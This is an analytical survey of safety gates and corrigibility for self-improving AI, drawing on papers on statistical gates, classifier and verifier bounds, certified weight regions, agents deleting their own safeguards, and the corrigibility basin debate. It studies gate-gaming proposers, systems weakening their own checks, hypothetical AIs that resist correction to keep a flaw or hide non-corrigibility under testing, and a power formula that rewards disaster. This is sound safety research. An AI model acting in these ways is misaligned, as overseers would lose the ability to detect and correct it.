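- The system sets each αₖ before attempt k, using only the earlier history, and the αₖ always add up to at most δ.
- For almost every history before an attempt, there is a reference distribution for the new evidence under which the test would accept with probability at most αₖ. This must hold even when the candidate really is better.
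- Any outcome that is impossible under the reference distribution is also impossible in reality, and no outcome is more than C times as likely in reality as under the reference. The constant C is finite and the same for all attempts and histories.

The chance of acceptance at attempt k is then at most Cαₖ, so the expected total number of acceptances is at most Cδ. With probability 1, only finitely many occur.

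For example, suppose each attempt uses ten fresh observations, each of which is a win or a loss. A useless candidate wins all ten with probability 1/1,024. Under the schedule 0.05/[k(k + 1)], the seventh test has an error level of 1/1,120, so from that test on, no candidate can pass even with ten wins. With 512 observations per attempt, the same cutoff comes only after about 10⁷⁶ attempts, so the theorem has no practical effect. A system can avoid the cutoff by collecting more evidence at later attempts. Resetting the budget would also let candidates pass again, but the system would lose the lifetime guarantee.

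The limited range of the score is a much tighter constraint. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a billion improvements can average at most 10⁻⁹ each. Suppose δ is 1% and, in the billionth test, the candidate does better on one example in a billion and never does worse. The exact binomial test would need 68 wins, which would take nearly 70 billion fresh examples on average. A very long chain therefore can't consist only of certified improvements on one fixed score. Most of its changes would have to be neutral, and this method is designed to reject neutral changes.

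### The Two-Gate rule

Another approach avoids dividing the error budget among tests but limits what the system can become. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies the "utility-learning tension," in which a change can raise a system's score now while destroying the conditions it needs to keep learning reliably from data.

The VC dimension measures the capacity of a family of predictors. It is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, a system that classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial of degree d can produce any labelling of d + 1 points. If the system may raise the degree whenever this improves the fit, it can eventually fit any training data perfectly, even if the labels are random.

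Unlimited capacity removes the guarantee. Suppose the system learns from m examples, and its family of predictors can label some set of 2m points in every possible way. If each of those points gets a random label and the examples are drawn from them, the system sees at most half of the points, and the labels it has seen carry no information about the rest. It will get half of the unseen points wrong on average, for an overall error of at least 25%, even though some predictor in the family makes no errors. With unlimited capacity, such a set exists for every m, so no amount of data is enough for every possible task.

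Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee that holds for every distribution exists if and only if the set of all predictors the system can reach has finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each family separately is not enough. A family with a single predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but a system that can move between all such families can reach every predictor.

This result underlies the concern in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that human corrections may lose their effect. But the theorem shows only that the guarantee disappears. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise well where worst-case bounds give no guarantee.

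Their Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if it passes both of these checks:

validation: error(new) ≤ error(old) − (2ε + τ)

capacity: the new family lies within a fixed family of VC dimension at most K

The measured errors come from a validation set that the system does not train on. ε is large enough that, with high probability, the measured error of every predictor in the fixed family is within ε of its true error. The new version's true error is then at most ε above its measured error, and the old version's is at most ε below. Since the new version's measured error is lower by at least 2ε + τ, its true error must be lower by at least τ.

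The system can reuse the same validation set for any number of changes, because the bound on ε covers the whole family at once. The developer has to fix the family, the cap and the thresholds before looking at the validation data. Every accepted change is an improvement if the validation set represents the family well, but many acceptances may be wrong if it doesn't. Because these errors would share a single cause (a common-cause failure), the statistical risk does not grow with the length of the chain. Yudkowsky asked for this form of guarantee in 2013.

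This guarantee requires a lot of data. With n validation examples, ε is roughly √(K/n), ignoring constants and smaller terms. For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, an ε of 0.01 would take about 10¹³ examples. The rule also allows few changes. Wang and colleagues show that the number of accepted changes is at most the initial error minus the best achievable error, divided by τ. If the system reuses one validation set, each accepted change must also lower the measured error by more than 2ε. Starting from an error of 30% with ε = 0.01, it can accept at most 14 changes.

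Wang and colleagues illustrate the theory with two small simulations. In one, a classifier can raise its polynomial degree step by step up to 30, with 150 training examples, 60 validation examples and 35% of the labels flipped. They compare the Two-Gate rule with alternatives, including one that accepts any increase in capacity if the training error does not rise. They set the constant in the formula for ε to 0.10. If this multiplies the whole term, the rule requires error to drop by about 15 percentage points. That is about the most any classifier could improve on guessing with 35% of the labels flipped, so the rule can avoid overfitting here mainly by rejecting changes. With a constant of 1, the required drop would be about 150 points, and no change could pass.

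The other simulation keeps the family fixed and limits how much the system trains. The rule stops training once the learning rates of all steps add up to 2.5, while the alternative runs for 50,000 steps. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, limiting this total limits the expected gap between training error and true error. The proof does not cover a system that chooses its learning rates in response to the training data, which a self-modifying system might well do.

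Both gates assume that the data come independently from one fixed distribution and that the system cannot weaken the gates. A system that gains by adding capacity has a reason to raise the cap, so Wang and colleagues require that the gates stay fixed, be enforced from outside the system, or change only through a further gate that preserves the cap. That further gate also needs protection, and they do not claim to have solved this regress.

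## Classifiers and verifiers as gates on each change

A statistical test judges a change by its results on fresh examples. Producing those results can be slow, so a developer might instead train a classifier to recognise dangerous changes by their features, as a spam filter recognises spam. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, argues that no classifier can keep a long chain safe while letting it keep improving, but that another kind of gate can. The paper is a March 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, Arsenios Scrivens. It repeats the proof of a theorem from a companion preprint and then tests the theorem.

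### Two conditions on a gate

Two numbers describe the gate at step n. The false acceptance rate, δₙ, is the chance that it accepts a change that is in fact unsafe. The true positive rate, TPRₙ, is the chance that it accepts a change that is in fact safe. Scrivens requires that

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite

The first condition sets a risk budget for an endless chain. The second prevents stagnation because, if a safe change comes up at every step, the expected number of accepted changes has no limit.

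The sum of the false acceptance rates has to be small as well as finite. If it is 5 and every proposal is unsafe, the chance of accepting none of them is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%.

### Why a classifier runs out of acceptances

Suppose the gate sees some description x of each proposed change, and that safe and unsafe changes can have the same description. Let ℓ(x) be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common x is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. If A is the set of descriptions that the gate accepts, then

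TPR = E⁻[ℓ(x) · 1_A(x)]

where E⁻ is an average over unsafe changes, and 1_A(x) is 1 if the gate accepts x and 0 otherwise. Weighting each unsafe change by ℓ turns a count of unsafe changes into a count of safe ones.

Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. For any α above 1, it gives

TPR ≤ (E⁻[ℓ^α])^(1/α) · (E⁻[1_A])^(1 − 1/α) = C · δ^β

with β = 1 − 1/α. The average of 1_A over unsafe changes is δ itself. The constant C depends on how different safe and unsafe changes look, but not on the gate. For example, suppose that each change gets a score, and that the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart. Then α = 3 gives C ≈ 2.72 and β = 2/3, so making δ a thousand times smaller makes the limit on TPR a hundred times smaller.

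Now let the false acceptance rate fall as a power of the step number, δₙ = c/nᵖ with p above 1, so that the first condition holds. The bound becomes

TPRₙ ≤ C · c^β / n^(pβ)

The sum of these terms is finite whenever pβ is above 1. A larger α brings β closer to 1, so for every p above 1, some α makes pβ exceed 1. If C is finite for that α, the expected number of safe changes the classifier accepts is also finite, however long the chain. With δₙ = 0.01/n², which adds up to 1.6%, and the two bell curves above, the best possible classifier would accept an average of 0.25 safe changes in an endless chain.

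The theorem requires the same C to hold at every step, so it doesn't apply to a developer whose tools for examining changes keep getting better. The tools wouldn't have to improve very fast. If the centres of the curves started 2.3 standard deviations apart and slowly moved to 9.3 over a billion steps, a classifier could keep to the 0.01/n² schedule and accept about half of all safe changes throughout. It is unclear whether anyone could build such tools, or confirm that the curves keep their shape so far from their centres.

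### Risks that fall more slowly

The theorem also has an exception, which Scrivens acknowledges by restricting the result to power laws. One example is δₙ = 1/(n(ln n)²), starting from n = 3, which falls more slowly than any power law with p above 1 but still has a finite sum. For the bell curves, the best classifier's true positive rate exceeds δₙ by a factor of very roughly e^√(2 ln n). This factor grows faster than any power of ln n, so it eventually exceeds (ln n)². From some point on, each TPRₙ is therefore larger than 1/n, which makes their sum infinite and means a classifier can meet both conditions.

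This exception matters more for the theory than for a developer, because the number of acceptances grows extremely slowly. A separate result limits them for any finite chain. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best gate with a given δ accepts the changes with the highest ℓ. For the bell curves this means

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

where Δ is the separation, the distance between the centres in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Each extra bit of δ buys less TPR than the last, so it's best to divide a budget B equally among N steps. The most safe changes that a classifier can expect to accept is then

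N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

For a million steps, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, the allowed δ is 10⁻⁶, and Φ⁻¹(10⁻⁶) is about −4.75. Adding the separation gives −3.75, and Φ(−3.75) is about 8.7 × 10⁻⁵, so the gate can accept at most about 87 changes. A gate that accepted half of all safe changes and no unsafe ones would accept 500,000.

| Steps | Budget B | Separation Δ | Most safe changes a classifier can expect to accept |
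|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1 | 87 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 1 | 290 |
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 6.7 | about 500 million |

A budget of 1 is generous, because it would allow a 63% chance of at least one false acceptance if every proposal were unsafe. The separation of 0.09 is about the highest that Scrivens measured in three simulated robots, and at that level a classifier is barely better than a gate that accepts one change in a million at random. The last two rows assume the billion steps in Yudkowsky's demand and a total risk of 1%. They differ only in the separation, which depends on the information available to the gate and on where the changes come from.

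### What a better proposer changes

The actual risk at step n is uₙδₙ, where uₙ is the share of proposals that are unsafe and δₙ is the false acceptance rate. In Scrivens' main experiment, uₙ is about 81%, because each proposal adds random noise to the weights of a robot controller. Competent engineers, or a competent AI system that isn't working against them, should make a smaller share of unsafe proposals. If one proposal in a thousand is unsafe, a classifier with a separation of 1 can run for a million steps at a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000 and accept one unsafe change on average. It would also accept about 18,000 safe changes, compared with 87 at a false acceptance rate of one in a million. If uₙ falls as 1/n², even a gate with constant error rates keeps the total risk finite while accepting an unlimited number of safe changes.

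A proposer that learns what the gate accepts may also shrink the separation between safe and unsafe changes by producing unsafe ones that look safe. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves a related impossibility result for systems whose evaluation has no time limit. When proposals can depend on the gate, no gate that always reaches a decision can be guaranteed to accept every improvement and reject every other change.

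### Eighteen failed classifiers

Scrivens tested the theory on a neural network with 240 weights that steers a simulated robot past three round obstacles. A controller is unsafe if it lets the robot's centre enter an obstacle. All 18 classifier set-ups failed to meet the two conditions. One gate, trained once on 200 examples, accepted 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. A deep network that classified all its training examples correctly still accepted many new unsafe changes.

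The number of failures makes these results look more informative than they are. Any gate with a constant false acceptance rate fails the first condition, so even a very good classifier would have failed. On synthetic data with a separation of 2, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and Scrivens counted that as a failure. The tests show that these particular classifiers were poor at telling safe changes from unsafe ones.

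The theorem can't explain why the classifiers failed in some of the tests. A simulation with fixed starting points decides whether a controller is safe, so the weights fully determine the answer. A gate that sees all 240 weights could in principle accept exactly the safe controllers, with δ = 0 and TPR = 1. The likelihood ratio is then infinite for every safe controller, and the bound C · δ^β doesn't limit the gate. Safe and unsafe changes overlap only when the gate sees a summary, such as the 13 measurements that Scrivens gave to some of the classifiers. The classifiers that saw all the weights more likely failed because a thousand training examples were too few to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe controllers.

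### A ball of safe weights

Scrivens' alternative starts from one controller that the simulation has already found safe. Suppose that it never brings the robot closer than a distance m to any obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. This distance is the safety margin. Suppose also that changing the weights by a total distance d can never shift the robot's path by more than L × d. The number L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how strongly the output can respond to a change in the input. If the new weights lie within

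r = m/L

of the old ones, the path shifts by less than m, so the robot still misses every obstacle. The weights within this distance form a ball, and the gate accepts a change only if it stays inside. In the main test m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so r was 0.0073. Checking the distance took 0.01 milliseconds, while running the simulation took 410.

The preprint has drawn little published comment. One response, harryfloyd's essay *Most Verification Is Just Bigger Classification*, contrasts a classifier, which gives only a verdict, with a verifier, which shows reasoning that others can challenge. That is an advantage, since people can inspect m and L. But "accept if the distance is below r" also sorts changes into two classes. The bound does not apply to this rule because someone has proved that a whole region of weights, the ball, contains only safe changes, whereas the theorem assumes that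 safe and unsafe changes overlap everywhere.

### Smaller steps for the verifier

The results for the two gates are not directly comparable. The classifiers screened changes that added noise of 0.01 to each weight. Such changes typically move the weights a distance of 0.155, about 21 times the radius of the ball, so the verifier would accept fewer than one in a million of them. It accepted none when Scrivens ran it on changes of this size. A gate that ran the full simulation on each change accepted 78 safe changes and no unsafe ones over 200 steps.

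The verifier's main result, 500 acceptances in 500 steps, came after Scrivens cut the noise to 0.00033 per weight. Every proposal then fell inside the ball, where all changes are safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. The 500 changes must also have been separate variations on one controller rather than a chain, because random steps of this size, each starting where the last one ended, would usually leave the ball on the third step.

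Scrivens also tested the verifier on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, changing only 147,456 added weights. The model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. The verifier had a true positive rate of 0.352, and all 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe. With only 50 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, so the claim of zero false acceptances depends on the Lipschitz constant. Scrivens estimated this constant from samples and multiplied it by five as a safety margin.

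In this test, however, Scrivens capped the ball's radius at 2.53, far below the 97 given by dividing the margin (16.31) by the estimated constant (0.168). Eight of the 100 changes Scrivens tested outside the smaller ball were unsafe. If any of those eight lay within 97 of the centre, the estimate was wrong, and only the cap kept the gate from accepting them.

### How far a chain of balls can go

A system that stays inside one ball can change itself any number of times. The safety of every change depends on the same two numbers, m and L. If both are correct, no change adds risk, which is the form of guarantee Yudkowsky asked for. But the system can't move further than r from where it started.

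To go further, Scrivens uses ball chaining. When the system nears the edge of its ball, the simulation checks the new version, measures its margin and draws a new ball around it. Scrivens describes the improvement this permits as unbounded, but the geometry does not guarantee that. Suppose that L is the same everywhere and the system moves a fraction f of the way to the edge. The margin at the new point may have shrunk to (1 − f)m, which would reduce the next radius to (1 − f)r. If this happens every time, the distances add up to

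fr + f(1 − f)r + f(1 − f)²r + … = r

so in the worst case an endless chain of balls reaches no further than the first one. It gets further only if the new margins turn out larger than the worst case.

How the margin changes depends on the task. On a simulated robot arm, it roughly doubled over ten balls, from 2.88 to 5.61, but "safe" there meant an average reward of at least −20, so a better controller was also a safer one. When Scrivens put obstacles in the arm's workspace, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001. By the sixth ball, the arm had covered 96% of its total distance and its reward had stopped improving. The best controllers for such a task may lie close to the edge of what is safe, where the balls become tiny.

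One of the five runs with obstacles also accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. This cannot happen when the margin and the Lipschitz constant are both valid, so at least one of them was wrong. Ball chaining uses estimated Lipschitz constants. Scrivens also calculated the constants analytically for controllers with up to 17,408 weights, but for the largest controller this gave a ball hundreds of times smaller than the estimated constant did.

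The largest test fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. Of these, 158 stayed inside the ball and were accepted. The other 42 left the ball and went to a safety check with ten adversarial prompts, which all of them passed. Scrivens reports that the model moved 234 times the radius of one ball. If this is the distance from its starting weights, as in the robot experiments, 43 balls in a row can account for at most 43 of those radii. Most of the movement would then have come from steps that landed well outside the verified region and were kept because the model passed ten prompts.

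Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts. 20 of the 49 checks failed, and the final model scored 0.98, below the 1 required for safety. The radius in the first run came from a margin of 1.0, which appears to be the share of prompts that the model handled safely. If so, the ball would guarantee only that the share stays above zero. The share also has no Lipschitz constant, because it jumps when the model switches between refusing a prompt and not refusing it. Scrivens says that the experiment validates the mechanism rather than the safety check, but the ball's reliability is still limited by that of the property it protects.

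For long chains, the number of re-checks matters most. In the ten-prompt run, the system needed a re-check about every five steps. At that rate, a billion steps would need 210 million re-checks. To keep the total risk at 1%, each re-check could carry a risk of at most about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. This limit is only five times looser than the limit for checking every step separately.

### Larger regions with proofs

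In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for the largest region of weights that they can prove meets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. Finding the largest region is intractable, so they restrict the search to simple shapes, such as boxes that give each weight its own allowed range. They use methods for bounding neural networks to prove that every set of weights in the box meets the requirement. Unlike a ball, which has the same radius in every direction, a box can allow a wide range for a weight that hardly affects the earlier task.

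Instead of rejecting an update that leaves the region, the system can move it to the nearest point inside. *SafeAdapt* (2026) does this for agents that learn from rewards by clipping each weight back into its range after every update. The guarantee doesn't depend on the proposer, because it holds for any training method and any training data, even data chosen to do harm.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also show what limits a long chain. If each new task adds a requirement, the weights have to stay in the overlap of all the regions, which can only shrink. The certificate also has some probability of being wrong, because it relies on an estimate of the requirement from a finite sample. All updates in the region share this risk because one calculation covers them all. Because the requirement is an average, it allows rare disasters.

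### Safe by the stated property

Zero false acceptance, like a proof, guarantees only the property that someone wrote down. A controller that avoids every obstacle in 100 scenarios may hit one in the 101st, and GPT-2's perplexity is unrelated to whether people can stop a system.

A gate on the weights can also miss changes elsewhere in the system. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) models a self-improving agent as frozen weights plus a scaffold, the changeable code and prompts around them. The range of edits open to such an agent can grow while its weights stay the same. A ball verifier would measure a distance of zero and accept every scaffold change.

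Some systems verify what the agent produces and leave its changes to itself largely unrestricted. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents rewrite their own methods for proving theorems, but a fixed program that they can't alter checks every proof. A bad rewrite can make an agent useless without causing the program to accept a false theorem. This works because a proof contains everything needed to check it, unlike most actions in the world.

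A verifier can correctly judge that a system is safe after a change and still miss that the change made it more fragile. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents that edit their own written instructions, four of which were safeguards against misusing another person's login details. Two of the four were each sufficient alone, so deleting one barely changed the misuse rate as long as the other remained. The paper counts a set of safeguards as protective if the misuse rate is at most 5%, and defines the margin as the smallest number of deletions that would raise the misuse rate above that level.

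So and colleagues then ran hundreds of loops in which each step proposed deleting a safeguard. In one loop, a gate that checked every relevant test task for new harm accepted three deletions in a row. The margin fell from 2 to 1, but misuse of login details rose only from zero to 2.5% of runs. When they gave the same instructions to a weaker model, which followed the remaining safeguard less reliably, it misused login details in 57.5% of runs.

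More evidence made one gate worse at preserving a safeguard. In a second environment, So and colleagues made one safeguard lower performance, so that deleting it raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points. A gate that tested for significant improvement on 20 tasks kept all six agents protected, but with 40 tasks it kept none of them protected. The larger sample made the gate better at detecting that the deletion improved performance, so it approved the deletion even though it was making fewer mistakes by its own criterion.

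Freezing the safety instructions prevented this loss, as did a gate that removes each safeguard in turn and checks that the rest still work. At 30 runs per removal, testing four safeguards takes 120 extra runs for each proposed change. Testing the removal of every pair of safeguards as well would take another 180.

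## Corrigibility as a standard that corrects its own errors

A gate has to stop a bad change before the system adopts it. A chain could tolerate some bad changes if the system helped people find and undo them. Corrigibility is the disposition to let overseers correct, change or stop the system, and to help them do so. As a control standard, it would require every version to be corrigible and to build corrigible successors, but a version could still contain errors.

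### Christiano's argument

In 2017 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the first version does not have to meet this standard exactly. He compared two agents that have each learned a slightly distorted version of their overseer's preferences. One pursues what it has learned and, like the agents that protect their existing goals, prefers successors that share its preferences. The distortion therefore persists, and it may get worse if later versions fail to pass their preferences on correctly.

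The other agent is corrigible, so it prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It knows those preferences only approximately, but it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve, so it tries to build a successor with a smaller distortion.

If this is right, a region of starting points leads to acceptable outcomes. Christiano called this region a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a process starting anywhere in it keeps moving towards the same place, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The first system has to start in the basin, though not necessarily at the bottom. He saw a danger that a large enough change could throw the system out of the basin.

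He had in mind "act-based" agents, which choose each action by what the overseer would want in the short term. An agent that serves people's short-term preferences well will be corrigible if they want it to be. If they are unhappy with how corrigible it is, it has misjudged their preferences.

A commenter in a later discussion gave two simpler examples. If an AI system obeys only polite requests, people can politely ask it to turn itself into one that obeys all requests. Engineers can reprogram a space probe by radio, and can even change the programming language it accepts. But if they upload a program that doesn't work, the probe won't respond to any later signal.

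### When errors shrink and when they grow

A simple model makes the claim more precise. Suppose that a single number, eₜ, measures how far version t is from what its overseers want, and that

eₜ₊₁ = k × eₜ + η

Here k is the factor by which the existing error changes from one version to the next, and η is the new error that each change adds. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. With η = 0.01 and no error at the start, it gives these results:

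| k | Error after 100 changes | Error after 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 26 | 3 × 10²⁰ |

When k is below 1, the error levels off at η/(1 − k), no matter how long the chain is. An error in the first version also fades. With k = 0.9, a system that starts with an error of 0.8 has an error of about 0.19 after 20 changes. Christiano's first agent has a k of 1 or more, and he claims that corrigibility brings k below 1.

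The basin also has an edge. Suppose people can correct the system only while its error is below 1. The usual error of 0.1 with k = 0.9 is well below this limit, but with k = 0.99 the error gradually rises to 1, leaving no margin for a larger error than usual.

A low k protects only against errors that come in small steps. If a single change can push the system past the edge, the limit of 10⁻¹¹ per change for a billion-step chain still applies to such jumps, even if k is zero. Corrigibility could therefore greatly loosen the requirement on drift, but not the limit on sudden failures.

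A system can also be wrong in many ways at once, and each kind of error has its own k. Suppose 99 kinds have k = 0.9 and one has k = 1.05. After 50 changes the average error is 0.12, hardly more than the 0.10 that overseers would see if all 100 kinds had k = 0.9, but the one growing error has reached 2.1. The dispute over Christiano's argument is about whether k is below 1 for every kind of error that matters.

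### Flaws that protect themselves

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argued that most, but not all, possible flaws in a corrigible system would correct themselves. He thought that if the system ran long enough, it would probably develop a flaw that would not correct itself.

His main example is an AI system that tries to do whatever its supervisor wants. As it learns more about her, it realises how much she cares about her best friend, and because it tends to adopt her attitudes, it starts to care about him too. It then wonders what it would do if she turned against him, and decides to make a small exception: it will always help her unless she tries to hurt him. From then on, it has a reason to resist any attempt to remove the exception.

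The exception might never affect the system's behaviour, so a count of disobeyed instructions would show almost no error. Byrnes made the same point with a system that does whatever its supervisor wants unless this would drive Amazonian frogs to extinction. It looks more than 99.9% corrigible, but it would work against anyone who tried to make it 100% corrigible. Whether a flaw fades depends on whether the system will let people remove it, and a small flaw can be as hard to remove as a large one.

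Byrnes described two other ways a flaw could persist. Part of a system might undermine the system's corrigibility without the rest noticing, and the system would then make bad decisions about how to modify itself. Or its understanding of what people mean by their instructions might become distorted, which would affect how it interprets their corrections.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that any goal can drift, so drift was no special reason to be pessimistic about corrigibility. For example, an AI system trained to make money might decide that it would earn more if it enjoyed its work, modify itself to enjoy it, and end up working constantly for no pay. Shah expected agents to get better at keeping their goals stable as they become more intelligent. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain can't do anything sensible for long, but an adult who knows what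 the buttons do can avoid them. For Shah, the basin argument applies to an agent that can already keep its goals stable. If such an agent's definition of corrigibility is 95% correct, it will help people make the definition 100% correct.

Byrnes accepted that this would be true under some definition of "95% corrigible", and thought finding that definition would be extremely useful. But he did not think a system's wish to keep its goals would be enough. A system can't know what it will learn until it has learned it, and if its goals have shifted by then, it no longer wants to shift them back. He also asked whether a system would become intelligent enough to keep its goals stable before it became intelligent enough to be dangerous if they drifted.

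The order matters in the model as well. Suppose k is 1.05 for the first 100 changes and 0.9 afterwards, because the system has become better at preserving its goals. The error passes 1 at the 37th change. If people can't correct the system beyond that point, the improvement comes too late and may only make the wrong goals more stable.

Shah's reply shows that corrigibility may be no worse than other goals in this respect, but a developer who relies on it needs it to be better. Byrnes suggested, among other things, keeping an old version of the system unchanged, periodically showing it what the new version is doing, and letting it reverse any change it considers harmful. This would give the chain a fixed reference point, as long as the old version can still understand the new one.

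### When the overseer's wishes change

Even a system that moves steadily closer to its overseer's wishes may change those wishes. In an exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai imagined an AI system that openly offers to discuss whether the user should adopt some value, and then honestly presents the arguments on both sides. Its understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased, and it is very good at making arguments easy to follow. The user could question it at length, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a mistaken value.

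Dai asked whether such a system should be corrigible to the user as he was at the start or as he is now. If the standard is the original user, nothing corrects the system once it has changed his mind. Corrigibility to the current user does have a basin of attraction, but the system can move that basin by changing his mind.

Christiano chose the current user. He replied that the system should influence people's values in the way they want it to, and that it could be cautious about irreversible commitments, as they would be. He suggested that changes in jobs, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries might have had a larger unwanted effect on values than AI will. He agreed that corrigibility leaves this problem open, but considered it less urgent than corrigibility.

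The difference shows up when the target in the model moves. Suppose each change to the system shifts the overseer's wishes by 0.001 in the same direction. With k = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the system's error relative to the overseer's current wishes never exceeds 0.11. But after 1,000 changes those wishes have moved by 1.0, and comparing the system with the current overseer would not reveal the shift. People could still stop and correct the system, but they might no longer want to make the corrections they would have made at the start.

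Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, argued that an overseer and a corrigible AI system together form an agent, which may have a distorted version of the overseer's true values. For example, the overseer may give too much weight to a current ideology or take no interest in arguments against his own moral beliefs. To conclude that the pair is safe, one has to assume another basin of attraction, around human values. But if that basin exists, a system that learns human values directly might also be safe without learning them exactly. Corrigibility would then lose part of the advantage that Christiano claimed for it.

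One commenter guessed that the basin exists but is thin in some directions and thick in others, so people would have to be careful. Dai doubted that they would be, since by what he called a generous estimate only three people were studying these questions in relation to AI risk. Another commenter defended corrigibility, saying that it aims to avoid locking in the wrong values, whereas a system that learns values directly might lock in its best guess. Dai answered that an overseer who doesn't want to hear objections can lock in bad values too. With a system that learns values, people could at least examine what it had learned about how the overseer feels about changing his mind.

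This objection is less damaging than Byrnes's to the case for human control, because the overseers can still inspect, stop and correct the system. But it undermines the claim that a corrigible chain leads to acceptable outcomes.

### Flaws that tests can't reveal

People can correct a flaw only if somebody notices it. Jeremy Gillen (2025) argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that people will quickly fix the flaws they can see, leaving the ones that matter most.

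He compares the task to building a cargo ship of a new design that has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. Leaks and drag show up on the lake, so they are easy to fix. Most of the work is estimating how the ocean will differ from the lake, including the force of the waves and the effects of salt and rust, and making each part strong enough. If the builders fixed only the problems they saw on the lake, the ship would pass every test there and then sink in the storm.

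Some flaws may appear only after an AI system has helped to run ten large research projects, improved its own design with its engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does. For instance, a system might behave well because it imagines an overseer's approval, but consult this imagined overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. It would look perfectly corrigible in early tests, but the habit would stop guiding its behavior once it thought it knew more than the overseer.

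The system's help may not solve this, because before the shift it has to guess what will go wrong, just as its engineers do. Current training methods add to the problem. The easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train the system on examples of it, but this may only teach the system to pass the tests, which removes the engineers' evidence of the flaw. In the model, visible errors have a k below 1, while hidden errors stay the same or grow, and the measured total falls either way.

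Gillen considers several replies. One is that every flaw people fix must improve the odds. He agrees, but expects the benefit to level off once the visible flaws run out. Another is to take the system through each shift slowly and test it along the way. He answers that a system as skilled as a good researcher may know when someone is testing it, so it could hide that it no longer wants to be corrigible. Monitoring the system's written reasoning might help, but a system can't write about a conflict it hasn't discovered yet.

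A commenter suggested a middle ground, in which the system starts to notice a problem while it still wants to help, and warns its overseers. Another commenter observed that people often lose their religious faith in stages and may have suspicions long before they change their minds. Gillen accepted that such warnings could sometimes work, for example if a system gradually noticed that it was coming to know more than its overseers and told them. But he expected many other changes to be too fast or too messy to catch.

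He concludes that the iterative approach is "near guaranteed to fail". He reached this view by imagining many designs that would pass every available test and estimating how many would later go wrong. He admits that such an exercise can produce too many implausible flaws or miss real ones. The exercise makes hidden flaws credible, but it gives little basis for saying how likely they are. He would rather have engineers understand in advance why corrigibility will last. In MIRI's original idea, the designers have to get corrigibility right at the start, and only the system's other properties benefit from later correction.

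### Harms's revision of his own proposal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, had relied on the basin argument himself. In 2024 he proposed training AI systems for corrigibility alone, an approach he called Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). He argued that other goals can give a system reasons to resist correction. Unlike almost all other useful goals, corrigibility gives a system no reason to protect that goal from change, so a nearly corrigible system should help people make it fully corrigible.

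In 2025 he described three flaws in the proposal. The most dramatic was in his mathematics. He had defined a person's power as the difference between two averages:

power = (value to the person when their actions follow their values) − (value to the person when their actions follow some other, random values)

An AI system that maximised this difference was supposed to become obedient. But it can also increase the difference by making the second average worse, and Harms had overlooked how it could do so.

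To see the problem, suppose the person is equally likely to have values A or values B, and an outcome is worth 1 if it fits the person's values and 0 if it fits the other set. If the system always does what the person asks for through their actions, the first average is 1 and the second is 0.5, so the power is 0.5.

Now suppose the system can tell which values the person really has. It obeys if their actions don't match those values, and otherwise causes a disaster worth −10 under both sets of values. The formula compares the two cases while holding the system's knowledge of the person's values fixed at the random ones. The second average is then −10. The first is −4.5, because the outcome is worth −10 half the time and 1 the other half. The power is the difference, 5.5, so the system would choose this policy over obedience. Real people's actions usually match their values, so in practice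 this policy would nearly always cause the disaster.

Harms considered dropping the second average, but then a system given an ambiguous instruction might gather power for itself until the meaning became clear. He decided to keep the formula only as a warning. No other researcher who had read his work seemed to have noticed the error, though few people had checked the mathematics closely.

Gillen had also persuaded Harms that the basin metaphor can mislead, because it suggests that a nearly corrigible system is only a small change away from a fully corrigible one. A small change to a neural network can have a large effect on its behaviour, and a small improvement in corrigibility may require a completely different design. Harms imagines a case where every neural network can get close to perfect corrigibility but none can reach it. Developers would then have to build an almost entirely new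 mind to reach it, and a change that large could move the system out of the basin.

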